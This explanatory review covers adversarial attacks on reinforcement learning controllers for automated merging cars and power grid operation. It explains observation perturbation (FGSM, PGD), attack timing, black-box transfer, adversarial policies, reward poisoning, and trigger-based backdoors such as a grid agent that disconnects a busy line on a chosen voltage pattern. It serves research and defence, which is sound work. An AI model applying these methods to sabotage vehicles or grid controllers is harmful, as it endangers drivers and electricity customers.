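# Adversarial manipulation of reinforcement learning agents in autonomous driving and power grid control

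## What are learned controllers, and how do they cooperate?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers have trained controllers for cars, traffic signals and electricity grids this way, mostly in simulation. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately making a learned controller act badly by tampering with its inputs, training or surroundings. How successful this can be depends on what the controller optimises and how much it relies on other controllers.

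### Merging cars and a lost power line

Cars on a motorway on-ramp have to find a gap before their lane runs out, and cars already on the motorway can make one for them. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) trained automated cars to do both in simulation, alongside simulated human drivers. Each automated car observes the presence, relative position and relative speed of the nearest five vehicles within 150 metres. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of five actions (move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on), and a conventional controller turns the choice into steering and throttle.

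The reward is a weighted sum of four terms. A collision scores −1, with a weight of 200. Speed scores 0 at 10 metres per second and rises to 1 at 30, with a weight of 1. The headway term, with a weight of 4, is positive if the car is more than 1.2 seconds behind the one in front and negative if it is closer. The last term, also with a weight of 4, is a penalty that grows as a car nears the end of the ramp without merging. A car on the main road travelling at 25 metres per second with 30 metres clear in front earns 0.75 for speed and 0 for headway, since it is 1.2 seconds behind the next car, whereas a crash would subtract 200.

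A transmission grid moves power over high-voltage lines between substations, the nodes where lines, power stations and local networks connect. If lightning knocks out a line, the power it carried takes other routes, in proportions that depend on the resistance of the remaining lines, and may push one of them past its limit. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee et al., 2021) illustrates one remedy, in which the controller moves a line from one busbar (the conductor that lines attach to) to another within a substation. This redistributes the power and brings the overloaded line back within its limit.

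The agent in that example observes the grid's layout, generation and consumption, and the flow on each line. Besides switching, it can change the output of power stations. Its reward at each step is a constant minus the running cost, which includes energy lost in the lines and changes to generator output. After a blackout, the reward is zero.

### The decision process

Both problems have the same mathematical structure, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. On the grid, the power flow equations determine most of the transition function, and the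 randomness comes from weather and demand. On the road, the transitions depend on vehicle dynamics and what human drivers do.

The agent's rule for acting is its policy, $\pi_\theta$, a function from what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training searches for the $\theta$ that maximises expected discounted reward, which Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, writes for a grid agent as

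$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all randomness, including any in the policy. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so at five decisions a second, a reward 20 seconds away counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of its full value. Pan and colleagues leave the discount out, which causes no problem when an episode has a fixed length.

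The formula uses an expected value, so it penalises crashes without forbidding them, and a designer sets the size of the penalty. Chen and colleagues tried several collision weights. With a weight of 10, the collision rate in medium traffic was 0.1. From 100 upwards it was zero, and raising the weight a further hundredfold only slowed the cars, from 24.09 to 23.62 metres per second. They settled on 200, though zero recorded collisions in medium simulated traffic is still a fairly weak guarantee of safety.

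### The grid task and its vocabulary

Grid agents are usually tested in Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) is the introduction for entrants with no background in electricity, and a few of its terms are enough to follow the research.

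Every power line has a thermal limit. The heat in a line rises with the square of the current, so 10 per cent more current means 21 per cent more heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags too near the ground, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues name this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Voltage must also stay between 90 and 110 per cent of its nominal value. Engineers usually state voltage in per-unit, a fraction of nominal, so this band is 0.90 to 1.10. Inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current, can help keep voltage within this band. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, or the grid's frequency drifts away from 50 hertz (60 in North America). A drift of about 2 hertz will probably bring down the whole system.

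When a line overloads, operators first switch lines in or out, or split or join busbars, because these remedies are cheap. If that fails, they redispatch, which means ordering some power stations to produce more and others less. This usually costs money because it overrides the market. As a last resort, they shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting customers.

Operators also have to prepare for faults. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within all its limits after the loss of any single element, whether a line, a generator or a transformer. For example, two parallel lines that each carry 60 megawatts and have a limit of 100 break the rule, because if one fails, the other has to carry 120. They would meet the rule if each carried 50.

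*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which ran on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. An agent had to run a grid for a simulated week, divided into 2,016 five-minute steps. At each step it observed the complete state of the network. The available actions were switching and redispatch. The agent could simulate an action before committing to it, but the simulation did not reveal future demand or faults. A line that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, and the agent then had to wait a few hours before reconnecting it. The episode ended as soon as any consumer lost supply. In one of the two tracks, a scripted opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times.

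Pan and colleagues' reward is zero after a blackout, as in the L2RPN environment, but competitors could train on any reward. The organisers scored the outcome separately: −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than an agent that never acts, 80 for getting through the week, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, rewarded its agent only for how long it survived, and averaged 59.26 on one track and 51.06 on the other. No team earned any points for cutting operating costs.

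L2RPN considerably simplifies grid control. The simulator handled voltage and the balance of supply and demand, so the agent mainly had to keep lines from overloading.

### Why engineers want them

The most obvious reason to use learned controllers is speed. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025) describes another merging controller, in which each car decides ten times a second. Each decision cycle took an average of 11.7 milliseconds on a small desktop computer. Grid operators have minutes to decide, but they have far more to consider. Kelly and colleagues say that it is impossible to simulate the full range of switching options in real time, so operators rely on past experience, which worked well when power flows were predictable but works less well as wind and solar grow.

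Even a small power grid has many possible layouts. For the 2019 competition's grid of 14 substations and 20 lines, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) gives $2^{20}$ combinations of lines in and out of service, about a million, not counting changes at the busbars. Pan and colleagues count around $3.88 \cdot 10^{76}$ possible layouts for a 118-substation test grid. An agent picks single moves from a list rather than choosing among all these layouts at once. The list has 405 moves for the 14-substation grid and had more than 70,000 in the 2020 competition, where every leading team cut it to 1,000 or fewer.

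Learned controllers are also attractive because good models are scarce. Conventional optimisation needs the exact electrical properties of the power network, and Pan and colleagues point out that operators often do not know them. On the road, the established alternative is to predict the traffic and re-solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes heavy computation and an accurate model of human drivers. A learned policy does its heavy computing beforehand and needs no equations when it acts, but its training still depends on a model. Nobody can let an untrained agent experiment on a live grid, so it learns in a simulator, which contains whatever errors its builders left in it.

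The evidence on how much learning adds to grid control is mixed. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested several agents on the 14-substation grid for up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. An agent that did nothing survived 847 steps on average, while a standard deep Q-network, one of the basic reinforcement learning methods, survived only 89. Their best agent lasted 7,937, but it searched through simulated sequences of actions whenever the grid came under strain instead of relying on a neural network's first answer. In the 2020 competition, all the learned agents in the top ten also checked their proposals in the simulator before acting, and a hand-written expert system with 200 preselected actions took second place on one track. Learned grid controllers often combine a policy with rules and simulation, and Marot and colleagues imagine them as assistants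 to human operators, not replacements.

### Teams that see only part of the picture

The L2RPN agent works alone and observes the whole grid, whereas each merging car acts alongside others and observes only part of its surroundings. Grid control can also be divided. Large countries split it between several centres, and a controller for inverters may have data only from its own part of the network.

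The standard formalism for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by nine components. It has a set of agents, $\mathbb{I}$, and a set of states, $\mathbb{S}$. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions, $\mathbb{A}_i$, and its own set of observations, $\mathbb{O}_i$. $T$ gives the probability of the next state, which depends on the actions of all agents together, and $O$ gives the probability of what each agent then observes. $R$ is a single reward for the whole team, $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Because a single observation may leave out important information, an agent's policy normally depends on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far.

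These problems are very hard to solve exactly. Amato estimates that an agent with $|\mathbb{A}_i|$ actions and $|\mathbb{O}_i|$ possible observations has roughly $|\mathbb{A}_i|^{|\mathbb{O}_i|^{\mathcal{H}}}$ policies to choose from over $\mathcal{H}$ steps. A car with five actions and only two possible observations, fewer than a real car has, would have $5^8$, or 390,625, policies over three steps. Two such cars would have about 150 billion pairs of policies.

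So researchers approximate, usually through centralised training with decentralised execution. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, calls this the dominant way of coordinating learned agents. During training, normally in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the true state and all the agents' observations and actions. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own observations.

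One version trains a critic, a second network that estimates how well the team is doing, and uses its estimates to correct each agent's policy. The critic can use information that no single agent will ever have. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this is legitimate as long as the policies do not depend on that information, because the critic is not used after training.

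Another version addresses how each agent can learn whether its own action helped when the team gets a single reward. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The algorithm learns a joint value function $Q^{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})$, which estimates the future team reward if the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. It builds that function from individual values $Q^i(\tau^i,a^i)$, where $\tau^i$ is agent $i$'s own history. After training, agent $i$ takes the action with the highest $Q^i$.

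The simplest way to combine individual values is to add them. Suppose a ramp car's controller assigns a value of 3 to cutting in and 1 to waiting, while the controller of a car on the main road assigns 4 to easing off and 0 to holding its speed. If each chooses its highest-valued action, they reach the best joint value, 7, without communicating. If the manoeuvre turns out to be worth 9, the algorithm raises both controllers' values for those actions to close the gap. Over many thousands of runs, each action is paired with many different actions by the partner, so an action that seemed good only because of what the partner did gradually loses its high value.

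Adding two separate scores cannot capture how the value of one car's action depends on what the other car does. Easing off, for example, helps a lot if the other car cuts in and very little if it waits. QMIX, a widely used later method, combines the values more flexibly while still ensuring that the agents' individual best actions together form the team's best joint action.

Chen and colleagues got around the credit problem differently. They rewarded each car with the average over itself and its neighbours, and compared this with an average over all automated cars. The team-wide reward worked in light and medium traffic. In the densest setting, with four to six automated cars among three to five human drivers, it failed, and the cars ended up with a negative score. Six cars is not a large team. (Strictly, separate rewards take the problem outside Amato's definition, which allows only one.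 Applied papers are loose about this, and Ibork and colleagues use the name Dec-POMDP while giving every car its own reward.)

Decentralised controllers can still share information. In Ibork and colleagues' system, cars learn about surrounding vehicles by radio, and a roadside unit sends them the average speed, density and queue lengths of the whole merging area. All the automated cars share one policy, as they do in Chen and colleagues' design, so any flaw in it is present in every car. Cooperation does seem to help. About 16 per cent of ramp vehicles merged without stopping or colliding when 5 per cent of vehicles were automated, and 93 per cent did when 60 per cent were automated. The collision rate of the automated cars fell from 6.27 to 2.66 per cent, which would still be far too high on a real road.

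These gains depend on the other cars behaving as they should. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (2023) describes a merging experiment in which training both vehicles together led to fewer collisions than training one alone, but only if the car in the target lane behaved optimally.

### When the error is physical

Engineers call a system cyber-physical when software measures a physical process through sensors and acts on it through motors, brakes or switches. Each action changes the next measurement, so the software and machinery form a feedback loop. Cars and power grids are both cyber-physical systems, so a software mistake can have physical consequences.

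In Chen and colleagues' simulator, a collision ends the run and every car goes back to its starting position. Similarly, L2RPN agents lose the rest of the week's reward after a blackout, and the next week begins with an intact grid. Training depends on these resets because an agent that learns by trial needs to be able to fail thousands of times. Outside the simulator, restarting the program does not undo a crash, repair an overheated transformer, or restore power to customers.

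Smaller errors also have lasting effects. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) notes that a grid operator's action affects which actions will be available later. A needless disconnection at noon may rule out the switching move that the evening peak requires, even if the software makes no further errors. Malik therefore objects to relying on the reward for safety. Maximising an average gives no firm guarantee against a rare catastrophe, however large the penalty, so he treats the thermal limit as a hard condition, $\rho_\ell(s_t) \le 1$, where $\rho_\ell$ is the load on line $\ell$ as a fraction of its limit. The condition must hold for every line at every step, whatever the policy proposes.

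## In what ways can a learned controller be manipulated?

Malik's condition applies to the true load on each power line, but a controller only has a measurement of that load. An attacker who can alter the measurement can change what the controller does without modifying its software. Attackers can also interfere with a controller's messages, commands, surroundings or training.

### Where an attacker can interfere

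*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes: the states an agent encounters or observes, its actions, its rewards, or the learned model itself. For cars and grids, it helps to separate false readings, false messages and hostile behaviour by others, because each requires a different kind of access.

An observation attack is a small change to what the agent perceives, chosen to make it act badly. On the road, an attacker might make the gap in the next lane look a few metres longer than it is. On a grid, an attacker might make an overloaded line appear to be within its limit.

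Controllers that cooperate also depend on messages. An attacker could give a merging car a false average speed for the traffic ahead, or give a grid controller a false report of how much power a neighbouring region is about to send. One such error can affect other agents in the team that the attacker never reached.

An attacker can also change the agent's action on its way to the machinery, without altering the agent's observations, so that a car's brakes never receive the order to slow down or a circuit breaker opens a line that the agent meant to keep in service. Wu and colleagues note that attacks on actions can often get past defences that check only the agent's observations.

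Someone with no access to the controller can still manipulate it by changing its surroundings. An adversarial policy is behaviour by another participant, often itself learned, that causes the controller to make mistakes. A hostile driver could move so as to make an automated car brake for no reason. The owner of a large fleet of batteries could time their charging to make a grid agent take a harmful switching action.

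Finally, an attacker can interfere before the controller is in use by tampering with the data or rewards it learns from, which is called poisoning. If someone altered a driving simulator so that tailgating earned a bonus, the cars trained in it would tailgate, and a grid simulator that no longer penalised overloads would produce an agent that tolerates them. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), researchers usually treat reward poisoning purely as a training-time attack, since a finished policy no longer uses the reward. Wu and colleagues describe a subtle attack by Sarkar and colleagues that interferes with when rewards arrive. Random delays and omissions reduced agents learning Atari games to nearly random play, and a targeted version produced the attacker's chosen action in 75 per cent of the targeted states.

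A backdoor is harmful behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. A grid agent with a backdoor might run the network well for months, then disconnect a busy line when one substation reports a particular pattern of voltages. The survey distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, in which the trigger is something rare that occurs anyway, such as a yellow car, so the attacker doesn't need to plant it after training. Both are hard to detect by watching the agent, because it behaves properly almost all the time.

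*Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors, considers it harder to poison agents that make a sequence of decisions than systems that make a single decision, because the attacker has to change a long-term objective. Attacks on observations, by contrast, need no access to training, and their methods came almost unchanged from attacks that already worked on image classifiers.

### The observation attack in mathematical terms

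Suppose the true state at step $t$ is $s_t$ and the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, so that the agent perceives $s_t+\delta_t$. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t),\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker looks for the perturbations that minimize the policy's expected return, which the agent is trained to maximize. $\|\delta_t\|$ is the size of the perturbation, usually measured as the largest change to any single reading, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed.

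*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The agent chooses its action based on a false state, but the action takes effect in the true one. A car that perceives a 30-metre gap as 33 metres still has only 30 metres to merge into. The paper also found that there may be no single fixed policy that is best against the strongest attacker. This complicates defence, because ordinary Markov decision processes always have a best fixed policy.

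Solving the attacker's problem exactly is difficult because each perturbation affects later states. Attackers therefore often simplify it by taking one decision at a time and pushing the policy away from the action it would otherwise choose. The best-known way to do this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. Applied to a policy, it is

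$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(\theta,s,a^*)\right)$$

Here $a^*$ is the policy's most probable action given the true state, and $L$ is a loss that rises as the policy gives $a^*$ less probability. The gradient $\nabla_s L$ shows whether raising each reading slightly would increase or decrease the loss. FGSM then moves every reading by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, about as much computation as one training step.

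One large step can miss, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$s^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\left(s^k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(\theta,s^k,a^*)\right)\right)$$

$\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any reading more than $\varepsilon$ from its true value back to the edge of the allowed range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached similar losses every time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments tested single decisions by image classifiers, so they don't show that PGD finds the perturbations that do the most harm over a whole drive or a week of grid operation.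 PGD remains the standard benchmark attack in image recognition, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

### A worked example

Imagine an agent that disconnects customers when a weighted sum of voltage readings passes a threshold. At the moment the sum is 0.01 short of it, so the agent does nothing. If an attacker changes reading $i$ by $\delta_i$, the sum changes by

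$$w_1\delta_1+w_2\delta_2+\dots+w_n\delta_n$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on reading $i$. The attacker does best by raising every reading that has a positive weight and lowering every reading that has a negative one. If no reading may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the sum then rises by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+\dots+|w_n|)$.

If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, each reading has to move by just over 0.01 to reverse the decision. If they add up to 5, just over 0.002 is enough. In per-unit terms, 0.002 is one hundredth of the permitted voltage band. Customers would lose power for no reason, even though no single reading would look suspicious.

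For a linear rule like this one, the gradient of the sum is the list of weights, so FGSM finds the best possible attack in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with $n$ readings and an average absolute weight of $m$, the largest change in the sum is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves no further. By this reasoning, a controller that reads hundreds of sensors is more exposed than one that reads five, unless its weights are correspondingly smaller.

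Researchers dispute how well this linear explanation applies to neural networks, which are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how image classifiers behave along the path from a normal image to its FGSM version. They were considerably less linear along that path than in random directions, whereas the linear explanation implies that they should be almost linear there. The example is exact for a weighted sum but only a rough guide to a deep network. FGSM works on both, whether or not the explanation is correct.

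### The first attacks on learned policies

Researchers began to try these methods on reinforcement learning in 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then applied FGSM to every frame the agents saw. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut an agent's score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but those trained with deep Q-networks were the most vulnerable.

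A budget of 0.001 allows a change of about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, which has 256 levels. Huang and colleagues note that the altered frames become identical to the originals when converted to that format. Their attacker therefore has to change the brightness values inside the software, after the camera has recorded them. They also speculated, based on work with image classifiers, that someone could confuse a lane-following car by painting on the road, but they didn't test this.

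Huang and colleagues also tried a budget that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Under this budget, the best attack altered a few pixels by a lot. In the game Pong, it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. At the same $\varepsilon$, these attacks did the most damage, though a person could see them.

### What the attacker has to know

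FGSM requires the gradient of the policy network, and so its parameters. An attacker who has these is called white-box, and one who doesn't is black-box. Black-box attackers often rely on transfer. They train a substitute policy for the same task, calculate perturbations against it, and use them on the real target. (Terminology varies. Demontis and colleagues call this gray-box, and keep "black-box" for attackers who know nothing about the system.)

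Huang and colleagues tested transfer with two attackers. The first knew the training algorithm and the network's design but not the random numbers that training started from. The second didn't know the algorithm either. Attacks were weaker the less the attacker knew, but in most games even the second attacker reduced scores significantly. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) took a similar approach against an agent that was still learning. The attacker trained one network to play as badly as possible and another to imitate the target, then used the imitation to find perturbations that would make the target choose the bad player's moves.

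Attacks can transfer very unevenly between policies. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. Of the adversarial states found against a policy trained with PPO, a common algorithm, 98 per cent also worked against a policy trained with another algorithm, A2C. Only 13 per cent of those found against the A2C policy worked against the PPO policy. Keeping a policy secret therefore may not protect it, though an attack developed on a substitute may fail against the real one.

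A policy may not stay secret. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Zhuang and colleagues that copies a policy by sending it inputs and recording its actions, without knowing beforehand what range the inputs should have. When all the cars in a fleet share one policy, as in both merging systems, anyone who extracted the parameters from one car would have white-box knowledge of all of them.

Demontis and colleagues consider white-box attacks often unrealistic but useful to designers, because they indicate how much damage an attack could do. The damage from a known attack is only a lower bound on the worst case, since a more harmful attack may exist.

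### Choosing the moment

An agent makes decisions in sequence, unlike an image classifier, whose mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. An attacker can therefore wait for the moment when an error will do the most damage, and the error then changes every later state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the agent's path for this reason. In the L2RPN simulator, for example, a false reading that hides an overload for a few five-minute steps can cause the line to disconnect, which weakens the grid for the whole afternoon.

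Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied when to attack. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ possible schedules, which is far too many to try, so they used a rule of thumb. At each step, they calculated

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

In one study, the attacker acted only when the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most likely and least likely actions exceeded a set value. In Pong, this gap is small while the ball is far away, because the agent's move hardly matters then, and becomes large just before the ball reaches the paddle. Across five Atari games, this method did as much damage as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks, which leaves less for a monitoring system to detect.

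Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found the same thing with a different signal. They attacked a Pong agent only when its estimate of future reward was high. Perturbing about 120 frames per game this way was very effective, whereas perturbing 125 at regular intervals did little. They also found that a perturbation calculated every tenth frame and reused in between worked as well as a fresh one every frame. Both timing methods need access to the policy's internal scores, or a good imitation of them.

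An attacker can also use the sequence to steer an agent towards a particular outcome. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict future frames of a game, searched thousands of possible action sequences for one that ended in a state they had chosen, and then perturbed the agent's view so that it took the first action. They planned again after each step. The agents reached the chosen state more than 70 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues report that Hussenot and colleagues perturbed the view of a deep Q-network playing Space Invaders so that it followed a policy of their choosing, and its score rose to nearly that of a stronger type of agent.

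### Manipulation without access to the inputs

Discussing the earlier work, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that most people on a road can't alter the data inside someone else's car. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what its camera records only by what they do in front of it. The researchers asked whether behaviour alone could have the same effect as perturbing that data.

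They tested this on pairs of simulated robots that play against each other. The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, and their policies were then frozen, as a manufacturer might do before selling a product. Freezing makes the attack simpler. Once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ no longer changes, it is just another part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition function

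$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

where $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_\nu$ the victim's. The attacker can therefore use standard reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning and no knowledge of the victim's parameters. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

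In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial one won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether the runner was reacting to what it saw, the researchers hid the blocker's position from it. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker, though it did worse than before against a normal one.

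The attack didn't always work. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It did worse still when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies. The victim then observed 15 numbers about its opponent's joints instead of 24. This result fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about the number of inputs, though the bodies also differed in other ways.

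These games also differ from driving in that one robot's gain is the other's loss, so a perfect player would have no weakness of this kind. Gleave and colleagues chose such games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity like driving. A car that correctly gives way to avoid crashes will also give way to someone who cuts in on purpose, which makes it harder to say which failures on the road are defects in the policy.

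### Why tests with random noise are not enough

Sensors produce errors without any attacker, and engineers often test controllers by adding random noise to their inputs. These tests can miss a weakness that an attacker could exploit, because the noise isn't chosen to change the controller's decision. Suppose the load-shedding agent has ten readings, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, so that the absolute values add up to 5. If every reading is wrong by 0.0021 in a random direction, most of the errors usually cancel out. The sum passes the threshold only if all ten errors push it that way, which happens on average once in 1,024 trials. An attacker who can change each reading by the same amount chooses the directions and succeeds every time. With a hundred readings and weights of 0.05 or −0.05, random errors would succeed about four times in $10^{27}$ trials, so no realistic number of noisy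 tests would reveal the weakness.

Kos and Song measured this difference on their Pong agent. Random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect and serious damage took about 0.05, whereas FGSM succeeded with 0.001. A system trained with random noise may still be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to a classifier's training images, and the classifier still misclassified at least 86 per cent of FGSM images, compared with 89 per cent for a similar classifier trained without the noise. Kos and Song found that retraining with enough noise did make their Pong agent more resistant, so the benefit seems to vary by task. Random noise also arrives at random times, so a test that uses it will rarely hit the few steps where an error matters most.

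Distribution shift occurs when conditions have changed since training, but nobody has chosen the new conditions to exploit the policy. For example, a car trained on dry roads meets snow, or a grid agent trained before a solar boom has to deal with sunny afternoons. To test whether their victims lost merely because an opponent lying on the floor was unfamiliar, Gleave and colleagues also ran them against robots that moved at random or not at all. These robots won less than 1 per cent of the time in the blocking and sumo games. The random robot put the victim's network into states nearly as unusual as the adversary did, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the adversary's 86 per cent win rate. In a third game, a penalty shootout, the random and motionless robots won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so unfamiliarity probably explains a good part of the effect there.

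### What researchers have tested so far

Wu and colleagues' survey, which covers work from 2021 to 2025, finds that most attacks still target the state side (observations, the environment and training data), while fewer target rewards or actions. The newer attacks require less knowledge of the victim, and several transfer between learning algorithms. According to *Angel or Demon*, adversarial policies succeed because a policy overfits to the opponents it trained with, and because training in competitive settings isn't guaranteed to reach a stable optimum.

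These results are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues note that attacks on neural networks have no common evaluation framework, and that lighting and viewing angle can weaken attacks in the physical world. Their summary of about two dozen works is rather loose, since it includes a method for speeding up training, which isn't an attack. Nearly all the works use video games, simulated robots or simple board-like worlds. Two involve a simulated vehicle, and none involves a power grid, although Pan and colleagues were already training grid agents against attacks in 2021.

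## Why can one manipulated agent disable a whole team?

Most of these attacks target an agent that works alone. When cars cooperate to merge, they react to each other, so a false reading in one car can change how the others behave even though their own readings are correct. Experiments have found that these reactions can either add to the harm or contain it.

### How the harm spreads

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits. Suppose a car on the ramp can either wait, which is worth 1, or cut in. Cutting in is worth 9 if the nearest car on the main road makes room and −200 if it doesn't, because the two collide. Cutting in is then the better choice if the other car makes room more than about 96 per cent of the time. Cars that learned the manoeuvre together, through centralised training, almost always make room, so the ramp car learns to cut in.

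Now suppose an attacker makes the ramp look empty to the car on the main road, which therefore holds its speed. The ramp car's readings are correct and its policy worked in training, but it moves towards a gap that isn't opening. It is soon halfway across the line with another car alongside, which almost never happened in training, so the policy had little chance to learn what to do. If it brakes hard, the car behind it on the ramp has to brake too and may also be in a situation it seldom met in training, so altering one car's readings has put three cars in danger.

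### Steering the rest of the team

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jieyu Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on one agent in a StarCraft team. StarCraft is a combat video game, and in the version researchers use, each unit on one side has its own learned controller. According to *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the attacker first learned a worst-case policy for the victim, then used gradients to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim followed that policy.

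This requires knowing the victim's parameters and controlling what it observes. Li and colleagues consider such access very hard to obtain for a car, so they gave their attacker neither ability. It controls one member of the team and can affect the others only through that member's behaviour, much as Gleave and colleagues' robot affected a runner by lying on the ground in front of it. The attacker trains in a simulator, where it can use the full state of the environment and a reward for harming the team. Once deployed, it has only its own observations.

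The difficulty is that everyone in a team influences everyone else. A common measure of the link between two agents is mutual information, which for the attacker's action $a^\alpha$ and victim $i$'s next action $a_i'$ is

$$I(a^\alpha;a_i'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^\nu)=H(a_i'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^\nu)-H(a_i'\mid s,a^\alpha,\mathbf{a}^\nu)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\mathbf{a}^\nu$ is the victims' current actions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An attacker can increase mutual information by making the victim's next move less predictable, which raises $H(a_i'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^\nu)$, or by choosing actions that reveal what the victim was going to do anyway, which lowers $H(a_i'\mid s,a^\alpha,\mathbf{a}^\nu)$. A robot that goes along with the others increases mutual information in the second way but does no harm. Training tends to produce this conformity because the victims' policies are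 frozen while the attacker's can change.

Li and colleagues therefore kept only $H(a_i'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^\nu)$ and replaced general unpredictability with a specific goal. During training, a second learning agent proposes a target action for each victim, chosen to harm the team in the long run. The attacker earns extra reward for making the victims more likely to take these actions. When the researchers put the conformity term back, the attack on one simulated running robot became weaker than Gleave and colleagues' original method.

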